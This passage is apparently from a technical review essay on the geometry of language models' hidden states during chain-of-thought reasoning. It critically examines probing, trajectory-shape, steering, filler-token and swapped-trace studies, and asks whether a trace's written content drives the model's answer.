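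To put many questions on one map, the program reorders the options so that the correct one always comes first. It also adds a landmark for each option, with a distance of zero to itself and equal distances to the others. t-SNE then flattens the data into two dimensions. It estimates which other points are likely neighbours of each point, then moves the points on a plane until the neighbours there match as well as possible. The maps show where correct and incorrect traces gather during each fifth of the reasoning.

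In these maps, incorrect traces often gather around a wrong option when only 20% to 40% of the sentences are done. Correct traces stay scattered until the last fifth, when they gather around the right option. Correct traces are also more likely than incorrect ones to favour the same option midway as at the end, although the overall match rate for the 70B model is only about one half.

A separate calculation supports the contrast between early and late gathering, but describes something slightly different. The researchers fitted the distance d_i after sentence i to log d_i ≈ α + βi, so that e^β below 1 means a trace is closing in on its end. For ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, e^β was 0.975 for incorrect traces and 1.026 for correct ones. A value of 1.026 means the distance grows by 2.6% with every sentence, or by about 36% over twelve. On this measure, correct traces drift away rather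 than converge slowly, so whatever brings them to the answer must happen near the end. The appendices are also inconsistent about d_i, which is the distance to the trace's own final state in one passage and to the correct answer in another.

The leading option midway through a trace matches the final one less often in incorrect traces than in correct ones, the opposite of what we would expect if incorrect traces settled early. The distance formula may partly explain this. In the example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, swapping the top two options moves the point by 0.16. Lowering the third option from 0.1 to 0.01 while keeping the top one at 0.6 moves it by 0.37, more than twice as far. A trace can therefore appear to move or settle because of changes among options that the model was unlikely to choose.

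One trace from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, shows the method at its best. The problem asks by what percentage an appliance's selling price exceeded its wholesale cost, and the right option is B, 28%. The model works out 28%, at which point the trace is within 0.077 of the correct answer, but then ends with "The answer is C", which stands for 36%. The distance rises to 0.182, so the map registers the change even though the two conclusions are only a few words apart. Such cases were rare, occurring in 9 of 500 traces.

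The same features can help to pick out good traces. The group trained a small classifier on them and used it to weight votes among many traces for the same question. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy rose to over 65%, from roughly 30% with unweighted voting. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the unweighted score is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. If every trace answered yes or no, reversing the majority vote would have scored about 70%.

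The space in *Landscape of Thoughts* represents how a model's belief is spread over the answer options. The paper states in an appendix that the method does not assume "a single global semantic manifold over all texts". A trace about trains and one about compound interest can occupy the same point if the model favours the correct answer to the same degree in both. The space is therefore semantic only in a very loose sense.

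### What flat pictures invent and hide

The published map of StrategyQA also shows a pattern that isn't in the data. With two options and distances that sum to 1, one number fixes each state, so all the states lie on a line. The map spreads them over a plane, so any structure across the second dimension comes from t-SNE, including the "wide, structured sweeps" that the group reads as a sign of step-by-step deduction.

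With five options there is more to show, but t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbors. The gaps between clusters, their sizes and the lengths of paths can change with the settings. The group says it defines all its core claims in the original space, but it uses the flattened coordinates to calculate speed as the straight-line distance from a trace's first point to its last, divided by the length of the path between them. Across four reasoning methods, higher speed went with higher accuracy, from a speed of 0.198 and accuracy of 75.8% for a tree search to 0.322 and 84.4% for plain chain-of-thought. It is unknown whether this relationship would hold in the original space. The contrast between early and late gathering is better supported, since it also appeared with two other flattening methods, UMAP and PaCMAP.

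Principal component analysis, the other common method, keeps the plane along which the points vary most and drops the rest, so points that are far apart can overlap in the plot. Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month features of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the circles seen in earlier two-dimensional plots also rise and fall along the third dimension.

A projection can also suggest states that do not exist. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in the name of a day and plotted the final vectors on the plane of the weekday ring. The points for each day were so scattered that they overlapped with those for neighbouring days and seemed to fill the gaps between them. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The scatter fell from 0.65 of the ring's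 radius to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together, without moving Monday towards Tuesday. In a reasoning trace, where the preceding text grows with every sentence, the same effect could produce a clear path even if the conclusion never changed.

### Traces as walks on a graph

A researcher can describe a trace without a continuous space by sampling many traces for the same question, cutting them into short steps, and grouping the steps that mean the same thing. For example, "2 × 16 = 32" and "the large pizzas give 32 slices" go into one group. Each group becomes a node, an arrow links two nodes whenever a step from one follows a step from the other in some trace, and every trace becomes a walk from the question to an answer. If the model goes back to check its work, the walk loops. This description doesn't depend on what lies between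 two nodes, so the empty stretches of the weekday ring would not be a problem.

The hard part is then the grouping. A sentence encoder is the obvious tool, but one that doesn't distinguish numbers well may group "the total is 40" with "the total is 48", which would make the graph wrong where accuracy matters most. Also, if A resembles B, B resembles C and so on, a simple procedure puts them all in one large group, even though the first and last are unrelated. Requiring every pair in a group to be similar prevents most of this, and a second language model can judge the doubtful pairs.

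A coarser graph uses whole strategies as nodes. For example, to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, a model can convert it to decimal and find the nearest powers of two, or it can count four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit and drop the leading zero. Walks on the graph show a model switching between the two methods to check itself, which would be hard to see in a cloud of points.

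But the same sentence can follow a sound calculation in one trace and a mistake in another, so a node is not a state in the sense of the argument's first premise. Predicting where a trace will end requires comparing its whole sequence of nodes with those of earlier traces. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference between steps and prefixes in *The Geometry of Reasoning*. Vectors for single steps jumped around much like a random walk on a graph, and the path was smooth only when each vector covered all the text so far. Some of that smoothness arises simply because two successive prefixes consist mostly of the same words.

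## Evidence that hidden states follow an ordered path

Because successive prefixes overlap, hidden states will follow some kind of path whatever the model is doing. For the first half of the third premise to hold, they must also pass through recognisable regions in a regular order, and that order must be related to the reasoning. Sun and colleagues published the most direct test of this in July 2026, in the proceedings of ACL, a major computational linguistics conference.

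### A region for each step

Sun and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Base has only learned to predict text, Instruct has also learned to follow instructions, and R1-Distill has learned to imitate traces from a stronger reasoning model. The questions came mainly from GSM8K (7,473 training and 1,319 test questions) and MATH-500 (500 harder questions). They prompted each model to begin every step with a label such as "Step 2:" and to put a marker before the final answer.

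They recorded the hidden state at the token just before each step label and just before the answer marker. If each step were one sentence, the pizza problem would give four vectors, one at the end of the question and one after each sentence. For each layer and step number, they then trained a probe to separate that step's vectors from all the others.

The probes for Step 1 were over 99% accurate at every layer of all three models. This is expected because the vector before "Step 1:" always comes from the end of the same prompt template, so the later steps are more informative. At the lowest layer, the probe for Step 5 was right 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, and it passed 90% only above layer 6. In the upper layers of Base and Instruct, the probes for Steps 3 to 5 were almost perfect. Probes trained on one model also worked on the others, with over 90% accuracy at the best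 layer for nearly every pair, so the regions exist before any reasoning training.

This pattern might still exist only because the prompt required numbered steps. To check, Sun and colleagues gave Instruct the GSM8K questions with a plain instruction to think step by step. Instruct still used "Step" labels in 64.5% of its responses. In the rest it wrote paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text, and they took hidden states at the natural breaks. Without retraining, the old probes reached 83% to 93% at their best layers across all the free-form responses, and at least 84% on those without "Step" labels. Probes trained on randomly shuffled step labels averaged 59%.

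That control is rather lenient. Each probe makes a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a vector belongs to Step 3. If six kinds of vector were equally common in the test data, a probe that always output "no" would be right 83% of the time. Sun and colleagues trained the probes to give both answers equal weight, which probably explains why the shuffled ones scored not far above 50%. But unless the test data were balanced too, the free-form scores of 83% or 84% are weaker evidence than they appear. The fixed-format scores, near 98%, are much harder to attribute to imbalance.

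### Progress or a step count

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model tracks its progress through the reasoning, but a simple count of the steps would explain most of the results just as well. Step 3 is three quarters of the way through a four-step solution but only halfway through a six-step one. The median solution had four steps for Instruct, five for R1-Distill and six for Base. Sun and colleagues treat the transfer of probes between these models as evidence that the geometry follows progress, but it seems to support a step count instead. A probe that recognises Step 3 in both short and long solutions has learned the step's number rather than the share of the work done.

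Some of the separation may not require a count. At the lowest layer, the probe for the answer marker was over 99% accurate in R1-Distill, compared with 80% in Instruct and 93% in Base. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning training makes the model converge on its ending at shallower layers. But a vector at that layer contains little beyond its own token, so a simpler explanation is that R1-Distill tends to write the same token, perhaps a particular line break, just before the marker.

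*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests progress more directly, by training linear probes to predict what share of a reasoning trace is complete. The training traces had up to 16,000 tokens, and the probes were tested separately on longer ones. Hidden states contained information about this share, but the signal weakened on longer traces. The probes may have relied partly on absolute position, which is an unreliable measure of progress when traces differ in length. The model may also be unable to predict how long a hard problem will take. Either way, there is stronger evidence that hidden states encode how much text has been generated than that they encode how much reasoning remains.

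### Where correct and incorrect solutions part

If the path is related to reasoning, it should differ between correct and incorrect solutions. Sun and colleagues measured how far Instruct's final-layer vector moved between successive recording points on GSM8K.

| Movement | Distance, correct | Distance, incorrect | Cosine distance, correct | Cosine distance, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Step 1 to before Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
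| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Both groups start out alike. On the final stretch, incorrect solutions move about 12% less.

Next, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from hidden states whether the final answer would be correct. They report AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and their best result was 0.87, at layer 29.

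| What the classifier receives | AUC, average over layers | AUC, best layer, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps only | – | 0.649 |
| Movement from Step 1 to Step 2 | 0.63 | – |
| Features of the next-token probabilities | – | 0.765 |
| Last point only | 0.81 | 0.859 |
| Last point and the movement into it | 0.83 | 0.853 |

Adding the path to its endpoint barely improves predictions of correctness. In the single run, including the last movement raised the average score from 0.81 to 0.83. Over three runs, the best score was slightly higher without the movement, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Sun and colleagues' own repeated runs therefore do not support their claim that correctness shows in where the model ends up and also in "how it gets there".

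The last prediction comes just before the answer marker, when a worked solution to a school arithmetic problem usually contains the answer already. The classifier may therefore be judging a finished solution, although the researchers describe the prediction as "mid-reasoning". When most of the work is still ahead, the AUC is about 0.63, roughly what the number of steps alone gives. Solution length does not explain the late signal, because the AUC stayed at 0.847 after the researchers balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions.

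The classifier's performance depends heavily on the format and the subject, though. When trained on GSM8K, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.64 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K with free-form answers. The step probes' performance dropped much less under the same changes.

Question difficulty is another possible explanation, because a classifier given many different questions can do well by recognising the hard ones, without learning to tell good reasoning from bad. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) raises this problem and compares hidden states only within the same question and at the same relative stage of the trace. Sun and colleagues could not make that comparison because they generated only one solution per question.

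### How direct the path is

GSM8K solutions have only a handful of steps. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, studied traces of many thousands of tokens from three open reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters each. They cut each trace into N segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states in each segment, which gives a series of vectors h_1, …, h_N at every layer. From the updates v_n = h_n − h_{n−1} and the overall displacement u = h_N − h_1, they computed three scores:

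net change = |u| / N

cumulative change = |v_2| + |v_3| + … + |v_N|

aligned change = the average cosine between v_n and u

Each score is averaged over the layers. Net change measures how far the hidden state ends from its starting point, relative to the length of the trace. Cumulative change measures the total distance it travels, and aligned change measures how consistently its updates point towards its final position.

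The tests were 198 graduate-level science questions, 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition and 180 route-planning problems, with five traces for each. Correct traces tended to have higher net and aligned change and lower cumulative change. The mean AUCs were 0.71 for net change, 0.73 for aligned change and 0.74 for cumulative change with its sign reversed. The best of three measures of confidence in the final answer reached only 0.59. (The appendix calls for some caution about exact figures. The correlations for Phi-4 on route planning repeat those for the DeepSeek model on AIME almost digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

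The obvious interpretation is that good reasoning heads for its destination while bad reasoning wanders. But all three scores also depend on length, and long traces are more often wrong. Suppose two traces both wander aimlessly, with every update of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. One makes 9 updates and the other 36. The overall displacement is the square root of the number of updates, so it is 3 for the short trace and 6 for the long one. The scores are then as follows:

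| Updates | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 36 | 0.16 | 36 | 0.17 |

The shorter trace looks better on every score, although neither has any direction at all.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) shows that, in practice, uncorrected path statistics mix the effects of difficulty with the mechanical effects of longer output across programming, mathematics and logic. Difficulty was still related to path geometry after correction for length. In competitive programming, where reasoning-trained models differed most clearly from comparable models without that training, harder problems produced more direct paths. A direct path therefore does not necessarily mean that a problem is easy or that the model is likely to solve it.

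Length explains two of Vilas and colleagues' results less well. First, when they computed the net and cumulative scores from partial traces cut at the same number of tokens, the AUC still passed 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. Second, they generated five traces per question, stopped them at 2,000 tokens, and had a small classifier use these scores to choose one to finish. This beat a majority vote among five complete traces in seven of nine combinations of model and test. Difficulty cannot explain this second result, because the classifier chose between traces for the same question. The gains were small, only one or two problems per model on AIME. Still, these results are better evidence than the headline AUCs that the movement itself is related to the quality of the reasoning.

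At the end of short arithmetic problems, hidden states moved less in wrong solutions than in correct ones, but over thousands of tokens, they moved more in total in wrong traces. These results therefore don't establish a general rule about how far hidden states move when the reasoning is wrong.

### Velocity, curvature and logic

Zhou and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, ask whether the shape of the path reflects the logic of an argument. They represent sentence t by a vector y_t, the average of the final-layer hidden states over its tokens. Attention has already mixed earlier sentences into these states, so the path is cumulative. The velocity is the difference between successive points,

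v_t = y_{t+1} − y_t

and the curvature comes from three successive points. Menger curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through all three, or equivalently

curvature = 4 × (area of the triangle) / (product of its three sides)

The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a triangle with sides 1, 1 and √2 and area 1/2, so their curvature is 4 × 0.5 / √2 = √2, or about 1.41. Three distinct points on a straight line enclose no area, so their curvature is 0. Doubling the triangle's coordinates halves the curvature to 0.71, although the path still turns through a right angle. The measure therefore depends on both the sharpness of a turn and the length of the steps around it.

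To separate logic from subject matter, the group had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps and then rewrite each one on 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. "A implies B" becomes a statement about moisture and thunderclouds in one version and about a firm's ability to pay interest in another. There are 2,430 sequences in all. The group then measured how similar the paths were when two sequences had the same logic, topic or language. For Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model, the results were:

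| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Position depends mostly on the language, while shared logic matters most for velocity and especially curvature. Five other models gave similar results, with curvature similarities between 0.46 and 0.58 when the logic was the same.

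The matched texts shared more than their logic, because the rewriting also preserved the number of sentences, their order and much of their form. In the group's published example, every version has three general rules, then two plain facts, then four conclusions, most of which cite earlier lines by number. If the hidden states change when the rules end and the facts begin, they will change at the same sentence in each version. The curvature may therefore follow the sequence of sentence types, which is related to the logic but much easier to detect.

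The shuffling test does not remove this problem. If each version were shuffled into its own random order, the third sentence of one text would be compared with an unrelated third sentence of another. The similarity would then drop sharply for recipes or travel directions as well. A stricter test would compare arguments that have the same sequence of sentence types but different logical connections between them.

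The models in this study also did no reasoning of their own and only read texts that GPT-5 wrote. The measurements are still genuine, because a transformer computes the same hidden states for a text whether it wrote or received it. But the order in the path may simply be the order that GPT-5 put into the sentences. Zhou and colleagues limit their claims to how models understand text, and they do not relate velocity or curvature to correct answers.

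### Smooth curves and switching regimes

Zhou and colleagues assume that the path is smooth. This assumption cannot be disproved on its own, because some smooth curve passes through any finite set of distinct points. For example, fitting a polynomial to each coordinate produces a smooth path through ten random-walk points in order. The researchers accept that a rigorous empirical test is impossible because text arrives in separate tokens. As an informal check, they plotted the step lengths for six answers to one mathematics problem and saw no abrupt jumps.

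Prediction would be better support. If the path has a real shape, a model's present position should help to forecast its next one. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, make forecasts of this kind with a rather different picture of the path. They take the hidden state at the end of each sentence, compress it into a shorter vector z_t, and assume that the model is always in one of a few regimes. In regime s, the vector changes according to

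z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

where A_s is a matrix and b_s a constant vector. Fixed probabilities govern the switches from one regime to another, and an algorithm infers both the rules and the regimes from the data. The path then consists of stretches, each with its own rule of motion, instead of one curve.

The group compared four pairs of base and reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets. The models used about three to six regimes on average, and some regimes matched recognisable activities. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime covered 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work, as labelled by another language model. Other regimes mostly covered calculation or the final answer. Movement through these regimes shows what sort of work a model is doing, not what it has concluded.

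The order of the sentences matters. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, the average stretch in one regime fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0 when the researchers shuffled the sentence vectors. The compression step could have created some of this persistence, because its training normally places neighbouring sentences close together, so the researchers repeated the training with randomly chosen, non-neighbouring sentences. The reasoning models still stayed in their regimes longer than the base models in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

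It is less clear that several regimes are much better than one rule. On GSM8K and MATH-500, switching between regimes raised R², the share of variance that the forecast explains, by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule, a real but modest gain. In all six comparisons, the gain was larger for the base model than for its reasoning counterpart, which is some evidence against the idea that reasoning training creates the regimes. Reasoning training also did not consistently make regimes more persistent. In the main comparison, the probability of remaining in a regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for Llama but hardly changed for the two smaller Qwen pairs. The most consistent effect of reasoning training was to make the switches less random.

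### Steering along the path

All of this evidence is correlational. To test whether the path influences the answer, researchers have to alter the hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

Sun and colleagues built an "ideal trajectory" by averaging the hidden states of correct solutions at each step. While Instruct solved new GSM8K problems, they checked its hidden state before every step and pushed it back towards the average if it had strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on six-step problems and from 67.69% to 75.38% on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The percentages fit groups of 171 and 65 questions, which would mean 13 and 5 extra correct answers. The baseline was the model without steering, so a push of the same size in another direction might also have helped.

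Even if the ideal trajectory itself produced the result, the result doesn't fit easily with the idea of reasoning as travel along a path. The trajectory is an average over thousands of different problems and contains nothing specific to any one of them, so pushing a model towards it cannot supply the missing step of an argument. The push might instead restore a general condition in which the model carries out its third or fourth step well.

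The ending of the trace responds to steering more clearly. Sun and colleagues computed the average direction from the step vectors to the vector just before the answer marker. Adding this direction to the hidden states shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it made the reasoning longer. Over a moderate range of strengths, the length changed fairly steadily, and weaker steering changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. Stronger steering caused repetitive loops. The prolonging direction from GSM8K also raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, or nine more correct answers. These results support the claim that a direction in the hidden states causally affects when the model finishes, but they don't establish a causal role for the whole sequence of regions before that point.

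The late correctness signal was hard to exploit. When the researchers always made the model write "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully" before answering, accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. They then intervened only on the 12.3% of solutions that their classifier flagged as likely errors. The most successful insertion, a label for one more step, corrected 26 of the 90 flagged solutions that were wrong and made 14 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 0.91 percentage points.

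Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their experiments as causal. In one, they applied the fitted rules of motion to the wrong regimes, and the forecasts got worse. This changes only their description of the language model, not the model itself, so it cannot show that the regimes cause anything. In the other, they intervened on a base model by nudging its hidden state every 20 tokens towards the regime that its reasoning counterpart would most probably enter next. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, it solved between 22% and 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

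The reported score without steering is zero because the test includes only problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, that problem has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of entering the test. In eight fresh attempts without steering, the model would solve it at least once with probability 57%. Some of the selected problems must be much harder, but without fresh unsteered attempts, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from steering.

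## Whether the content of the tokens moves the model

Steering experiments alter hidden states directly, whereas the second half of the third premise is about the text. It holds that the content of each reasoning step moves the model to its next state. But a trace could also improve answers by giving the model more token positions at which to compute, and the useful computation might happen in hidden states that the text describes badly or leaves out.

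Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, turns these possibilities into three competing hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What mainly carries the reasoning | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | A path through hidden states that hold intermediate conclusions | Hidden states often settle on a conclusion before the text states it, and altering them changes the answer even if the text is incomplete or wrong |
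| Text | The written steps | Altering a step changes the answer, and the model settles on a conclusion at about the point where it writes it |
| Compute | Extra serial computation in any form | Any method with the same budget helps about as much, with or without meaningful text |

The premise requires at least part of the text hypothesis to be true. The latent and text hypotheses are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because a written step can affect the answer only through the hidden states that the model computes from it. Evidence that hidden states matter therefore does not count against the text hypothesis. The two hypotheses differ on whether a written step adds anything that the hidden states would otherwise lack.

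### The case for each hypothesis

The text hypothesis has the strongest support in systems where the answer has to come from the trace. In some of them, the model translates a question into formal logic and a separate solver computes the answer from the translation, so an error in the translation becomes an error in the answer. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning is weaker evidence because asking for written steps both changes the text and adds computation, and either could explain why the answers improve.

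The compute hypothesis also has good support. Models often do better when they generate many solutions and take a majority vote, and a small model with enough extra computation can beat a much larger one. Wang objects that the hypothesis explains why accuracy rises, but not why particular hidden states predict the answer or why altering those states changes it.

The main support for the latent hypothesis comes from results on hidden states. Classifiers can predict from hidden states whether an intermediate answer is correct before the model finishes writing it, and strengthening a few internal features can improve reasoning without written steps. Wang also cites the success of continuous-thought models on tasks that reward exploring several options. This evidence is now weaker because GPT-2 models trained this way scored about the same on a logic test after researchers removed the continuous-thought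 vectors.

Wang concludes that researchers should adopt the latent hypothesis by default, except for tasks where the text is part of the solution and tasks that depend mostly on search. The case for this default would weaken if experiments with matched computing budgets repeatedly showed that changing the text has stronger effects than changing hidden states, or that extra computation alone produces the same gains.

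Wang's own experiments compared the best methods of each type on three open models, using the same amount of computation. Latent methods scored highest on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, by 1.9 percentage points. Text methods scored highest on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, by 2.3 points, and compute methods scored highest on problems from MATH, by 3.4 points. No type was clearly best at programming. Corrupting the text lowered scores by 4.9 points less than removing the relevant hidden states did on GSM8K, but by 1.9 points more on HotpotQA.

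The design of the tasks probably explains much of these results. On HotpotQA, a written plan controlled which documents were retrieved, so the text was bound to matter. On MATH, the setup included search and a program to check candidate answers. The experiments are good evidence that the importance of the text depends on how a task uses it, and weaker evidence that hidden states usually matter more than the text.

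### Why written tokens add depth and dots do not

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studies what happens when the extra tokens before an answer are meaningless, such as a row of dots.

Suppose a model has L layers and a researcher puts k dots between the question and the answer. Each dot adds L hidden states, so the model does more computation. But the dots are fixed in advance, so no result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer at the next position, and every route from the question to the answer still passes through at most L layers. If the model writes the k tokens itself, each token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and the limit rises to (k + 1)L.

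In complexity theory terms, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Adding a polynomial number of dots makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the model stays within TC⁰. On standard assumptions, a long enough written trace lets it solve problems outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

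So for some serial problems, the tokens have to record something about the work so far, and the compute hypothesis cannot hold for arbitrary tokens. But Levy and colleagues point out that the record need not be readable.

### What models do with filler

Pfau and colleagues trained a small Llama model with 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM. The model receives a list of inputs such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. The work can be divided among dots, because each dot can add one pair of inputs and the next layer can check whether a third input brings every digit to zero.

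The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions whose steps could run in parallel. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results were not enough. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on standard tests when given filler tokens.

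Some later models do benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer. Dots, placeholder Latin and repeats of the problem worked about as well. Extending the count to 3,000 gave 50.2%, so more filler did not keep helping. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of the problems. The gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning.

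The benefit also varies a lot between models. GPT-4.1 had no reliable gain, and filler reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems from 53.2% to 31.8%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the hidden states at filler positions in two very large open models. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. The paper used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers to find which tokens they make most likely. The intermediate values of the equations appeared at the filler positions.

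To test whether the answer depended on these values, they paired questions with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the attention keys and values at the dots from one question into the other. The answer that fitted the copied intermediate value rose from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases, so the dots contribute to the answer but don't fully determine it.

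Wang counts filler results as evidence for the compute hypothesis because a dot has no content. But the hidden states at the dots have content specific to the question, which also fits the latent hypothesis. On simple equations, Brauer and colleagues found that with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

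### Traces from the wrong problem

Dots are an extreme case because they look nothing like reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested traces that looked like reasoning but belonged to a different problem. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the A* search algorithm solving it, and the resulting path. For one group of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each trace described a search through an unrelated maze.

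Models trained on 500,000 examples solved 10.0% of mazes without loops when the examples had no traces, 79.9% when they had correct traces and 83.3% when they had swapped traces. On cave-like mazes, models solved 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given.

These results show that a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, but not that a model trained on relevant text ignores its content. Training only on irrelevant traces doesn't teach a model to base its answer on their content, so the model can use them as filler. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped only some of the training traces. Accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of swapped traces rose, which suggests that consistency across the traces matters a great deal.

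*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports a very different result. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations from iGSM, a collection of generated arithmetic word problems. A program can check every step of a trace against the quantities in the problem.

| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations (%) | Accuracy, 15 operations (%) | Accuracy, 20 operations (%) |
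|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |

Swapped traces were worse than no traces. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems, and the score at 20 operations is barely above the roughly 15% a model would get by always answering zero. The results may differ from those on the mazes because the answers take different forms. A path through a maze is a long series of tokens, so the model can keep working while it writes the path, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number.

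The scrambled traces are weaker evidence against the text hypothesis than they appear. None of them passed the checking program, and Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can be useful without being valid. But they scrambled only the beginning of each trace and left the later sentences intact. One unreadable block makes the whole trace invalid, even if most of its steps are still clear. Accuracy also fell as they scrambled more, as we would expect if the content matters.

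The model trained only on correct traces provides better evidence that the written derivation does not always produce the correct answer on unfamiliar problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations. About half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities or named one that was not in the problem.

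### Real traces against three controls

Ballon and colleagues ran similar comparisons on ordinary reasoning models without retraining them. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and both gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion. They tested the models on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, which have four options each, and on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten.

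Each model first wrote a full trace. The researchers cut it at every tenth of its length in tokens, added a stopping suffix and recorded the probability of each option letter as the next token. They took the most probable letter as the truncated answer. Across the models, accuracy rose from 30.8–42.3% with no trace to 49.0–73.1% with the full trace on GPQA Diamond, and from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4% on MMLU-Pro.

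They then replaced the trace with three kinds of control text of the same length.

| Text before the answer | What it shares with the real trace | Change in accuracy from no trace (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | Length | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Trace for another question | Length and style | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace, shuffled | Length and vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 |

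The ranges cover all five models and both tests. For every model, the real trace did significantly better than each control, which is strong evidence that length and style alone do not explain the improvement. The text has to be about the right question, and most of the benefit disappears if its tokens are out of order.

The comparison with random tokens is weaker evidence against the compute hypothesis. Random tokens are unlike anything the model normally reads, and Brauer and colleagues found that even scrambled counting helped less than orderly counting. The controls also don't match the serial computation behind a real trace. The model did that computation while writing the trace, before the researchers inserted it, and the text contains the results, which random tokens of the same length lack.

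A full trace often also states the answer. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b works out which of four planets is densest, settles on option D and repeats the letter before ending its analysis. A model given that trace only has to copy the letter. The steepest gains came after 60% of the trace, where such statements should be more common. A shuffled trace still contains the letter, which may explain some of its remaining benefit. Copying is an effect of the content, but it does not show that the earlier steps mattered. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give better evidence on this point, because their weaker models usually succeeded before the borrowed trace contained the answer.

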